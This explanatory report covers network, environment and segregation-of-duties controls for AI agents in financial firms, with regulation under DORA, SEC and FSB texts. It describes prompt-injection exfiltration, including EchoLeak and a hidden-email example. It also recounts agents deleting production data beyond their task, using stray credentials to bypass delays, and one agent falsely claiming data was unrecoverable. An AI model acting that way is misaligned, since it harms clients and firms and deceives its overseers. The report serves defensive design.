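# Network, environment and segregation-of-duties controls for AI agents in financial firms

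## What are these controls, and what does an AI agent change?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling software tools. Financial firms have begun to connect agents to client records, payments and trading systems, and three controls limit what an agent can do there. Limits on outbound network traffic restrict where a system can send data. Separate environments keep the machines used to build and test software apart from those that hold live client data. Segregation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no person or system can complete it alone. All three are older than language models, and firms already apply them to staff and ordinary programs. Firms depend on them more when they use an agent, because nobody fixes the agent's steps in advance.

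In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active use of agents. That figure includes the 29% who were piloting agents; the other 23% had reached the stages that the centre labels scaling and transforming. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), a summary from the centre's parent school, Cambridge Judge Business School, describes the same firms as "already experimenting" with agents, which is the safer reading. Fintechs, the younger technology-led firms, reported more use than traditional institutions, 57% against 45%.

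The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gathered these answers between October 2025 and January 2026 from firms that volunteered and graded themselves, which probably skews the results towards enthusiasts. The sample also leans towards small firms, which may lower the figure, since 57% of respondents with 50 or more staff were piloting or using agents, against 47% of smaller ones. A separate survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which the centre cites, found 42% of institutions using or assessing agents and 21% with agents in production. The two surveys found similar rates of actual deployment.

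A system that summarises policy documents counts the same in these percentages as one that prepares payments, so they don't show what the agents can access or change. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported little evidence so far of generative AI trading with full autonomy in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It did find firms exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare execution instructions. The board also describes a large bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. The bank's fraud team reviews and approves every new rule before it takes effect.

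### One request, from email to order

This invented example has the same structure. A wealth manager, a firm that invests money for private clients, uses an agent to read client emails, look up each client's investments, draft replies, and propose orders to buy or sell. A client writes that she needs £40,000 for a house deposit and would like to raise it from her bond fund. She owns 1,000 units of the fund, each worth £100.

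The agent's software combines her email with the firm's written instructions and a list of the available tools, then sends the combined text to the language model. This step may send the client's words outside the firm. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 63% of industry respondents ran internal workflows on models from outside companies. When such a model runs on the provider's own servers, every request to it is *egress*, meaning traffic that leaves a system or network for an outside destination. A firm that limits egress sends all outbound traffic through an egress proxy, a server that checks each destination against an allowlist of permitted ones and blocks traffic to any other. The allowlist must include the model provider's address, or the agent cannot work.

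The model only produces text, so it cannot open a database itself. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function, such as "get holdings for client 2041". Ordinary software around the model receives the request and runs the function. To do this, the software needs a *credential*, a password, key or token that shows a system who is asking. An adviser at the firm logs in under her own name, but the agent uses a *service account*, a login that belongs to software.

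The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends dedicated identities and credentials for agents. If the wealth manager's agent borrowed the adviser's login, it could do whatever she can do, and the firm's records would not show which of them had acted. A separate account also lets the firm apply *least privilege*, giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. The agent's account can read holdings but cannot change them. The framework treats this difference between read and write access as one of the main factors that determine what an agent can do, along with the systems its tools can reach.

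The *environment*, a self-contained set of servers, data and accounts in which software runs, determines which database the call reaches. Programmers write the agent in development, try it out in test, and release it to production, the environment that holds live client data and carries out real transactions. The morning's email arrived in production, so the call returns the client's true holdings. A copy of the agent in test may make an identical call when it receives the same email, but it should reach only a database of invented clients and a simulated order system, because its credential opens nothing else and the network gives it no other route.

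The agent next asks an outside vendor for the fund's current price, and the egress proxy checks that address too. The agent then saves a draft reply for the adviser to send and proposes an order to sell 400 units. The order system stores the proposal without acting on it, because the service account is allowed to create orders but not to release them. The order goes out only after the adviser compares the proposal with the client's email and approves it. This is maker-checker, a form of segregation of duties in which one party prepares a transaction and a different party approves it.

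### What each control can stop that the others cannot

Egress limits determine where data can go, environment separation determines which systems an action can reach, and segregation of duties determines who can complete a transaction. These controls overlap in daily use, so a firm with only two of them might not notice for a long time that the third is missing.

Suppose a stranger sends the wealth manager an email with a line hidden in white type on a white background. The line tells the agent to look up a client and then open a web page whose address includes her name and holdings. This attack is called prompt injection. If the model follows the instruction, the page's owner receives the client's data in the web request. The agent is authorized to run in production and to read the client's record, and no approver reviews the request because it doesn't involve an order. Only the egress proxy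 can stop the request, because the page's address is not on the allowlist.

Suppose a developer testing a new version of the agent tells it, between runs, to wipe the client notes. Somebody has copied a production credential into the test setup, so the agent deletes real clients' notes. No data has left the firm, and the firm never thought of deleting notes as a transaction that needs two people. A test environment with no working path to production would have limited the loss to invented notes.

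An agent can propose the wrong order by misreading an instruction, even with no attacker or stray credential involved. Suppose a client with £100,000 in the bond fund writes, "Keep 40 in the bonds and send me the rest." She wants to sell £60,000, but the agent proposes selling £40,000. Network and environment controls would let the order through because it comes from the right environment and goes to a permitted destination. An automatic cap on order size would also let it through because the amount is unremarkable. A second party can catch the error if they read the email and have the power to refuse the order.

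### How an agent differs from a program and from an employee

A reviewer can read an ordinary program's code before release, list the systems it calls and the order in which it calls them, and expect both to stay the same. An agent has a list of tools, but the model chooses the order in which to use them at run time, based on inputs such as the contents of an email. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and that some errors may appear only in live use.

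Approving the tools one at a time is therefore not enough. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) points out that individually authorised actions can combine into an outcome that nobody intended. At the wealth manager, reading a client's holdings and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but not when the agent does one and then the other. An approval also goes out of date. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's final October guidance as saying that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

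Text from outside can also steer an agent. A conventional program treats an email as data to file, search or display. Attackers have long hidden commands in such data, but programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate. A language model receives the firm's instructions and the client's email as a single stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. JPMorganChase describes agents as blurring the line between data and instructions. The bank calls for its most robust safeguards where an agent processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and has authority to act externally, a combination nicknamed the "lethal trifecta". The wealth manager's agent has all three properties. The bank considers lighter guardrails sufficient for confined agents that can only read.

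Trading programs have long been faster than people, but AI agents combine that speed with steps that nobody wrote down. The Financial Stability Board warns that the risks of agents can materialise "at great speed" and that watching their decisions in real time becomes impractical as their use grows. Requiring a person to approve every action does not solve this either. IMDA expects continuous approval to produce alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without examining it. Both points favour limits that work while nobody is watching, with human approval saved for the steps where a mistake is costly or hard to undo.

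In its final guidance, the board asks firms to recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals ..." Its June draft had suggested that firms adapt their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the board dropped that phrase from the final version, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

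The correction seems right, because much of what restrains an employee depends on her own caution and judgement. She can lose her job or her licence, and she may well phone a client before acting on an odd email. A firm can switch an agent off, but that threat does not make the next agent careful. Working hours and typing speed also limit the harm a careless clerk can do in a morning, while an agent has no such limit unless the firm builds one. A second agent's check on an order may also be weaker than a second clerk's, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

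### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

The wealth manager could write into the agent's instructions, "Never send client data outside the firm, and never release an order." This would probably help, but only by influencing what the model writes next. The instruction sits in the same block of text as the client's email, and there is always some chance the model's output will violate it.

An enforced limit sits outside the model. If the model produces a tool call to release the order, the order system checks the service account's permissions, finds none for that action and refuses. Nothing written in an email can change that result. A firm can tell an enforced limit from an instruction by assuming the model has already produced the forbidden request and tracing what happens next. If the request goes through, the firm has only an instruction. JPMorganChase means the same thing when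 it asks for controls that operate at the point of execution.

IMDA advises firms to enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can, rather than guardrails in the prompt, "which may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". According to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*, OpenAI acknowledged that both unapproved actions by its agents involved using the internet in ways that the prompt forbade. The agents still had an open internet connection. IMDA also suggests attempting disallowed actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold.

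Instructions can still reduce how often a model attempts something it should not, and they can cover matters that no permission can express, such as the tone of a reply or when to ask a client what she meant. Enforced limits are less flexible. An egress proxy checks addresses and an order system checks accounts and amounts, but neither can detect whether the client wanted the sale. Enforced limits also have to be set up correctly. The News reported that, in the same disclosure, OpenAI described a separate incident in which Irregular, an outside testing company, misconfigured a system and OpenAI's agents connected to the internet by mistake.

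## What goes wrong when the controls are missing or weak?

In the best-documented cases of AI agents doing harm, the enforced limits were too wide or did not exist. Financial firms had losses of this kind long before AI agents. At Barings, one trader also controlled the office that settled his trades, and Knight Capital and Citigroup each sent orders to market that their controls should have blocked. These controls address four kinds of agent failure. An agent can disclose data in response to planted text, destroy live data by mistake, hold permissions that its task never needed, or act outside its assigned task. Most of the public cases come from software companies rather than banks, so they are better evidence of how these failures happen than of how often they happen in finance.

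### Injected text makes an agent disclose data

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named the combination that exposes the wealth manager's agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison was writing only about data theft, but JPMorganChase's version broadens the third part to authority to act externally, which would also include making a payment.

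The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent fetches the data with the access the firm gave it for legitimate work. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of three things, which are access to client records, exposure to outside text and an outbound channel. A financial firm will struggle to remove the first two, because the agent needs client records to do its work and every client's email brings in outside text, so the outbound channel is the one left to remove.

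Willison lists more than a dozen products that were vulnerable to this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route data could leave by. Such routes are easy to underestimate. Data can leave through a request to a web service, the loading of an image or a link that a user clicks.

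No vendor can do this for a firm that assembles its own agent. Willison worries especially about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. If a bank's agent already reads client records, one team might connect it to a mailbox and another might add web search, creating the trifecta without anyone having decided to build it.

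A firm could instead try to filter out the injected text before the model acts on it. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sent 20 different emails would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through, and one who sent 50 would have a 92% chance. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who can see which ones failed may do better than this.

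EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot is designed to read a user's emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. It also reads whatever outsiders send to the user's inbox. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single crafted email could extract data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft already had a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, but the attack evaded it.

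Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. The flaw was made public in June as CVE-2025-32711 in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. GCVE's vulnerability record (2025) also lists no exploitation, though it rates the technical impact as total. EchoLeak shows that the attack path works in a mature product, even though no company is known to have lost data through it.

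Copilot's permission checks could not solve the problem, because the assistant was using the recipient's own access. The researchers described the fault as an "underprivileged email" gaining a connection to privileged data. An allowlist covering everything the assistant sends or displays would have stopped the data from leaving, even after the model had followed the instruction. But with a hosted product, much of that control depends on the vendor. A bank's egress proxy covers only traffic that crosses the bank's network, and Microsoft fixed the fault without customers installing anything. A bank can always give the assistant fewer records to read.

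A firm that builds its own agent can also keep most of the untrusted text away from the model. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe their system for checking the identities of credit applicants. Applicants' documents never reach the model. Software extracts the few fields that the decision requires, then removes personal details or replaces them with tokens. The list that links tokens to people stays inside the firm's controlled environment. The model therefore receives less private data and less untrusted content. But the agent can't settle unusual cases that depend on information outside those fields, so those cases go to a person.

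Guda and colleagues don't claim that this prevents injection, since an attacker could still hide a harmful value in one of the extracted fields. They propose an audit check that compares the factors behind each decision with the factors the firm's policy calls for. The check would flag a decision that injected text had pushed away from the policy, but it would miss an injection whose result agreed with the policy.

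### A destructive error reaches production

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent more than 100 hours building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

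Replit gave each app one database for both testing and live use, which SaaStr had not realised. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands, and these affected the live records because there was no separate test copy. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr found that Replit's system had no way to enforce it.

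The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that a backup existed. Heise online adds that, according to Lemkin, the records were real but the app was a demonstration, so he mainly lost working time. He could have lost the data too if he had believed the agent. A firm should know from its own tests whether it can restore a database, rather than rely on the system that deleted it.

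Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, better tools for restoring data, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making them. Under the current rules in Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most apps it can query a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database do reach production when the user publishes a new version. Replit first flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for the user's approval.

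That approval matters because publishing can still destroy data. If the agent renames a table and the user doesn't confirm the rename, the table's data is lost. On Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy wrote to the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases only in June 2026. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning-only mode would enforce a code freeze.

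Another deletion occurred in April 2026 despite separate test and production environments, because one credential gave access to both. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, stored its data with the cloud provider Railway and was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The problem began in staging, a test environment that imitates production, and ended with the deletion of production storage, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

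*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, retraces the agent's steps. The agent found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment. The agent used the token to order the deletion, which nobody had requested, as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It sent the command through Railway's API, where deletion was immediate. On Railway's website, the same command would have waited 48 hours, leaving time to undo it.

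Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The two companies agree on most of what happened but describe the backups differently. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said they were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command wiped both. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps further copies off site in case of disaster. Crane emphasized these arrangements more than the model's bad decision. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion route and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway had made it too easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

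In a third case the company denies that AI was the cause. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending. GeekWire summarises both sides. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment." Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect. It called the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

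These accounts are compatible, because a badly configured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro then chose to do so. Narrower permissions and a second reviewer would have stopped the deletion under either account, so the dispute matters little to a firm deciding what to build. Amazon itself added mandatory peer review for production access. It gave a similar explanation in March 2026 for problems on its shopping site, saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that, in that one, its systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader effect than it should have.

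Working backups matter whether a person or an AI agent causes the loss. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of an entire television season in October 2026. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the company's server. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system, but did not fully rule out AI. The case is weak evidence about agents, but a working backup would have saved the edit either way.

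### An agent holds more permission than its task needs

Amazon normally required two people to approve changes made by its AI coding agent, Kiro, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. But the agent had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected, so it could act without the second person's approval.

Excess permissions do no harm until something uses them, so a firm can have them for a long time without noticing. Guda and colleagues found this problem in an identity-checking system they had built, without an attack or outage to reveal it. The system handled know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish an applicant's identity before a financial firm takes them on, for a consumer credit product in the United States. One agent coordinated four others, which verified identity documents, fetched data from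 a credit bureau, checked which bank-transfer policy applied, and decided whether an applicant needed extra verification. The previous process, part manual and part rule-based, handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days for each. The agents resolved roughly four in five cases on the same day and sent the rest to human reviewers.

The paper describes its authors' own system, and the institution that ran it keeps the audit records confidential, so outsiders cannot check the account. The paper does report failures that a purely promotional account would have left out, which counts in its favour.

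The first of these concerned service accounts. The firm's access management system treated every user as an employee with a job description and could not create a credential limited to one agent's task. The team therefore gave the agents production accounts with far wider permissions than any single task required. Access reviews, in which a firm checks who can do what and why, found permissions that no role could justify. Nobody had misused a tool, but Guda and colleagues argue that the firm had still failed, because a regulated firm must be able to show that the agent *could not* have exceeded its task, and a log showing that it did not is insufficient.

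The proposed remedy is a policy gate, software outside the model that uses fixed rules to allow, refuse or escalate each action the agent requests. Before any tool runs, the gate checks whether the requested capability is on the list for the agent's role and type of work. It then checks whether the data may cross the relevant boundary and whether the agent is relying on a currently approved policy. If any check fails, the gate records the refusal and sends the case to a person. If all of them pass, it writes one log entry before the tool runs and another afterwards, so a crash in between shows up as a missing second entry.

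This works only if the lists are correct. Guda and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover a role that is misconfigured in the access system. Amazon's account of what happened with Cost Explorer describes a similar error.

The deployment's logs were also inadequate for audit. They recorded the agents' tool calls well enough for programmers to find faults, but did not link each call to the applicant whose case had prompted it. An auditor who started from a refused application could not reliably tell which documents and checks had led to the refusal, yet US credit law requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons when they turn somebody down. According to the paper's introduction, internal audit found the problem. According to its summary of failures, the tools also had no place for a case number, a deeper fault that came to light in production while the team was integrating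 the repair.

Every tool call must now include the case number, and internal audit can reconstruct the full sequence from that number alone. The team had to alter and retest every tool to add it. A firm that requires a case number before anyone builds the tools would avoid most of that work.

An agent can apply the wrong rule even when its actions are well recorded. The deployment's agents looked up the firm's policies in a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents from which software passes relevant text to the model. The compliance team dropped a requirement for extra verification of applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new policy, but a person had to approve it before it entered the store. Until then, the agents kept applying the old policy, and customers had to go through extra checks they no longer needed. Internal audit found the problem,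 which the system's own monitoring had not detected.

Here a human approval step, normally a safeguard, helped cause the failure. The paper gives inconsistent accounts of the step's history, attributing the delay to it in one place and describing it as part of the repair in another. The proposed improvement makes sense either way. If a newer policy has arrived but nobody has approved it, the software should treat the old one as doubtful and send the affected cases to a person. This keeps the approval step and stops the agents from applying a rule that compliance staff have already withdrawn.

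### An agent acts outside its assigned scope

An agent's permissions determine what it can do, while its scope is what somebody has asked it to do. The two rarely match, because firms grant permissions to accounts and usually assign tasks in ordinary sentences. PocketOS's agent went beyond its task when it deleted production storage to fix an unrelated problem. Abdelwahab suggests that agents are prone to this because they work from an interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift. He adds that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make matters worse.

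In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation, according to reports by OpenAI and the AI evaluation group METR. Reuters' sources said in November 2026 that no bank had been affected by incidents of this kind. But firms can report only the incidents they notice, and the KYC deployment shows how much a regulated firm's monitoring can miss.

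One way an agent can exceed its scope is by bypassing the gate that is meant to check its tool calls. Guda and colleagues prove that their audit check approves a case exactly when it meets all their rules, including those on permissions, current policy and redaction. The proof assumes that every tool call passes through the gate and is logged. If an agent can reach a service directly, through a stray script or another program's credential, the check may approve a case that broke the rules because the extra action isn't in the log. Guda and colleagues call this the dominant practical failure. PocketOS's agent similarly avoided the delay on Railway's website by using a token from the user's computer.

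A gate therefore needs support from the other controls. The agent should run in a sandbox, an execution environment whose access to files, networks and other processes is restricted from outside. The sandbox should contain no credentials except the agent's own, and the only network route to other systems should be through the gate. An agent that drifts from its task then has no other credentials to use and no way around the gate, though each new tool or connection can open one.

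The gate also cannot catch an agent that uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. Suppose the wealth manager's agent, while answering a client's question about her bonds, also looks up her former husband's portfolio. Its account may read any client's holdings, so the request passes every check. Guda and colleagues say their rules cannot prevent this kind of misuse. For each task, the firm could issue a credential that opens only one client's record and then expires. This takes more work, and some tasks, such as comparing fees across all clients, need wider access. For actions that move money, a second party can compare the proposed action with the original request. A kill switch, which stops an agent and blocks its pending actions, helps only once somebody has noticed the problem.

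### Which controls prevent a failure and which limit the damage

The KYC deployment's missing case numbers and outdated policy have rows of their own, because narrower permissions would have cured neither.

| Failure | Control that prevents it | Control that only limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text makes an agent disclose data, as in EchoLeak | An allowlist covering every outbound route, including images and links | Access to fewer records; removal of personal details before text reaches the model |
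| An agent destroys live data by mistake, as at Replit and PocketOS | Separate databases, with no production credential within the agent's reach; a second person's approval for changes to production | Delayed deletion; backups stored apart from live data; tested restores |
| An agent holds more permission than its task needs, as in the KYC deployment | A service account limited to one task, with a policy gate that refuses everything else | Regular access reviews; credentials that expire |
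| Nobody can connect an agent's actions to a client's case | Tools that reject any call without a case number | Human review of cases with incomplete records |
| An agent applies a policy that the firm has withdrawn | Software that holds affected cases while a newer version awaits approval | Internal audit, followed by correction of the affected cases |
| An agent acts outside its assigned scope | A sandbox with no other credentials and no network route around the gate; a second party's approval for sensitive transactions | Caps on the number and size of actions; a kill switch |

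## What do regulators ask for, and what do firms report doing?

The law already requires many financial firms to apply most of these controls. The relevant laws cover computer systems and client records in general and don't mention AI agents, but they apply to an agent because it runs on those systems and reads those records. Regulators have also published guidance specifically about agents, nearly all of it since late 2025. A firm can depart from guidance without breaking the law, although it may have to explain why to a supervisor.

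### Binding rules in the European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other financial firms in the EU. It covers risks from their computer systems and networks. The European Commission set out the technical detail in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which is equally binding and has lighter requirements for some small firms.

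Article 9 of DORA requires firms to build network connections that can be "instantaneously severed or segmented", to stop problems in one system from spreading to others. The Delegated Regulation also requires firms to divide their networks according to how critical and sensitive the systems are, keep records of connections and data flows, and secure the traffic between their internal networks and the internet. They must review their firewall rules, which determine what traffic may pass, at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

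Neither text requires a firm to block every destination that is missing from an allowlist. A bank could arguably let its agent open most of the web and still comply, provided the bank had recorded and secured that connection. But a record of where the bank's data legitimately goes would already contain much of what an allowlist needs. The wealth manager's record would list little more than its email system, the model provider and the price vendor.

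The rules on environments are more specific. Article 8 of the Delegated Regulation requires firms to separate production from development, testing and other non-production environments, including their accounts, data and connections. If a European bank had a token that worked in both staging and production, as PocketOS did, it would struggle to show that it had separated the accounts. Firms may test in production only for stated reasons, for limited periods and with approval. Any client data they hold outside production should normally be anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised.

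The rules on access and on software changes both require segregation of duties. Article 21 requires firms to grant access on "need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege" principles and to avoid giving anyone a combination of access rights that could defeat a control. A service account that could both create and release the wealth manager's orders would have such a combination. Article 17 requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it and carry it out. A European bank would therefore have to close the kind of gap that let Kiro act at Amazon without a second person's approval.

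Firms must be able to identify both the people and the systems that access their information, which supports giving each agent its own account. They must review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. An agent may gain a new tool in any week between reviews, so a firm would do well to repeat the review whenever it adds one.

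Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a firm remains fully responsible for its compliance when it buys technology from someone else, so a bank cannot excuse a failure by blaming the company that supplied its AI agent. DORA also requires some larger firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. It does not set a value above which a payment needs a second approver.

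### Binding rules in the United States

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Regulation S-P requires brokers, investment advisers, funds and some other securities firms to have written policies containing "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards" for customer information. The policies must be reasonably designed to prevent unauthorised access or use that could cause a customer substantial harm or inconvenience.

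The rule is binding but prescribes few methods. It does not mention egress proxies, test environments or maker-checker, so a firm chooses its own safeguards, and the SEC may later judge whether the choice was reasonable. An adviser whose agent combined all three parts of the lethal trifecta would have trouble defending that design, because security researchers have widely described the attack.

The SEC amended the rule in 2024, with compliance dates of 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones. Firms must now have a programme to detect and respond to such breaches, and must generally notify affected customers within 30 days of learning of one. If a firm cannot tell whose sensitive information the intruder reached, it must notify everyone whose information was on the affected system, except people it can reasonably rule out.

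That last requirement makes narrow permissions and good logs directly useful. Suppose the wealth manager were an American firm and the hidden line in the stranger's email had worked. If a log tied each tool call to a client, the firm might have to write to only one person. If the agent could read every record and the log did not show which ones it had opened, the firm might have to write to all its clients.

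The amendments also cover service providers that receive customer information, which would ordinarily include the provider of a hosted model. The securities firm must oversee these providers and have policies to ensure that they report breaches to the firm within 72 hours. Even when an allowlist permits an agent to send data to a model provider, the firm still has to know what happens to the data there.

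Banks are subject to the US banking agencies' Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards, which date from 2001 and are enforceable despite their name. They list measures that a bank must consider and, where appropriate, adopt, including access controls on customer information, dual control (a requirement for two people to act together) and segregation of duties. The passage on dual control concerns employees with access to customer information, so a bank has to decide for itself how it applies when an agent does an employee's work. The cautious reading is that duties should be divided as they would be if a person held the agent's permissions.

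The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, issued in April 2026, gives banks guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused, but it excludes generative and agentic AI. The security guidelines still apply to agents because they cover any system that holds customer information, whatever software runs on it. Supervisors also still expect a bank to operate safely and manage its suppliers. A conventional credit-scoring model would presumably stay within SR 26-2 even when an agent calls it as a tool, so the guidance could cover only part of a workflow.

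These duties apply whether or not an agent trades. If it can send orders to a market, other rules also apply, including the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 and the EU's standard for algorithmic trading.

### Guidance written with agents in mind

FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that an AI agent may act without human approval or go beyond what its user intended. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data, where to put a person in the loop, and how to restrict what the agent can do. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules apply whatever technology a broker uses.

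The Financial Stability Board gave more detail in its June 2026 draft, which it called a menu of practices and not an international standard. It suggested that firms limit an agent's dealings with external data, systems and other agents until they are confident that the agent can handle them safely. This limit covers more than egress, since a database inside the firm is also external to the agent. It is weaker than a permanent allowlist because the firm can lift it once confident, and that confidence may no longer be justified if the agent later gains new tools.

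On network security more generally, the draft proposed that firms record which systems are connected to the internet and ask whether each needs to be. It also proposed dividing the network around the most valuable systems, and giving agents and any sub-agents they create only the permissions their tasks require. The board added that ordinary access management has limitations for agents because it was built for human users. It suggested that software grant and withdraw permissions in real time according to context.

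For transactions, especially those involving customers' money, the draft suggested human approval or dual authorisation above a value chosen by each firm. It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment. These measures protect against different errors. With a £10,000 threshold and no other limit, an agent could make ten payments of £9,000 without anyone approving them. Without direct access, a person would at least have to handle all ten.

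The board recognized that human approval may not solve the problem, so it advised firms to look for reviewers who approve every recommendation unchanged, and for reviewers who override the agent so often that the agent must be misaligned with its task. Under the draft, firms would also assign monitoring after launch to people who did not design or develop the system. This applies segregation of duties to the agent's makers, who may be slow to see faults in their own work.

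The final text followed on 15 October 2026. According to CNA, the board said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks they pose. The board now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) confirms that the twelve practices remain voluntary and that large institutions, or those using AI in critical functions, may need more extensive safeguards than small ones.

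A risk-based trigger can catch actions that a value threshold misses. For example, an agent that changes the bank account for a client's withdrawals moves no money at the time, but it redirects every later withdrawal. The draft already mentioned human approval for high-risk actions, so the change is in emphasis and precision. Neither CNA nor DIGIT reports whether the board kept the draft's passages on dual authorisation and payment systems, so a firm would need to check the final text before citing them as current.

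The table compares the European, American and international texts.

| Instrument | Legal force | Date | Network traffic | Separate environments | Division of duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding in the EU | Applies from 17 January 2025 | Connections that a firm can cut or segment at once | Controlled testing and approval of changes | Access only for legitimate and approved functions |
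| Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | Binding in the EU | 2024; applies alongside DORA | Segmented networks, recorded data flows, secure internet traffic, firewall reviews | Production apart from development and test, including accounts, data and connections | No combination of access rights that defeats a control; independent approval of changes |
| Regulation S-P | Binding on US securities firms | Amended 2024; compliance dates in December 2025 and June 2026 | General duty to safeguard customer information | Same general duty | Same general duty |
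| Interagency security guidelines | Enforceable against US banks | 2001 | Access controls on customer information | Changes to systems consistent with the bank's security programme | Dual control and segregation of duties, where appropriate |
| FINRA's oversight report | Guidance for US brokers | December 2025 | Monitoring of agents' access and data handling | Testing of generative AI tools | A person in the loop; restrictions on agents' actions |
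| SR 26-2 | Guidance for US banks | April 2026 | Excludes agents | Excludes agents | Excludes agents |
| Financial Stability Board draft | Non-binding | 10 June 2026 | Limits on agents' external interactions; segmentation | Secure development; testing before and after launch | Human approval or dual authorisation above a value; restricted access to payment systems |
| Financial Stability Board final text | Non-binding | 15 October 2026 | Security controls against AI-specific threats | Regular testing and monitoring | Risk-based triggers for human approval |

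The guidance on agents gives the least attention to separating environments, perhaps because its writers assume that firms already do it. The Replit and PocketOS deletions suggest that this assumption is unsafe, at least outside finance. The older European regulation is a better guide to how a firm should separate its environments.

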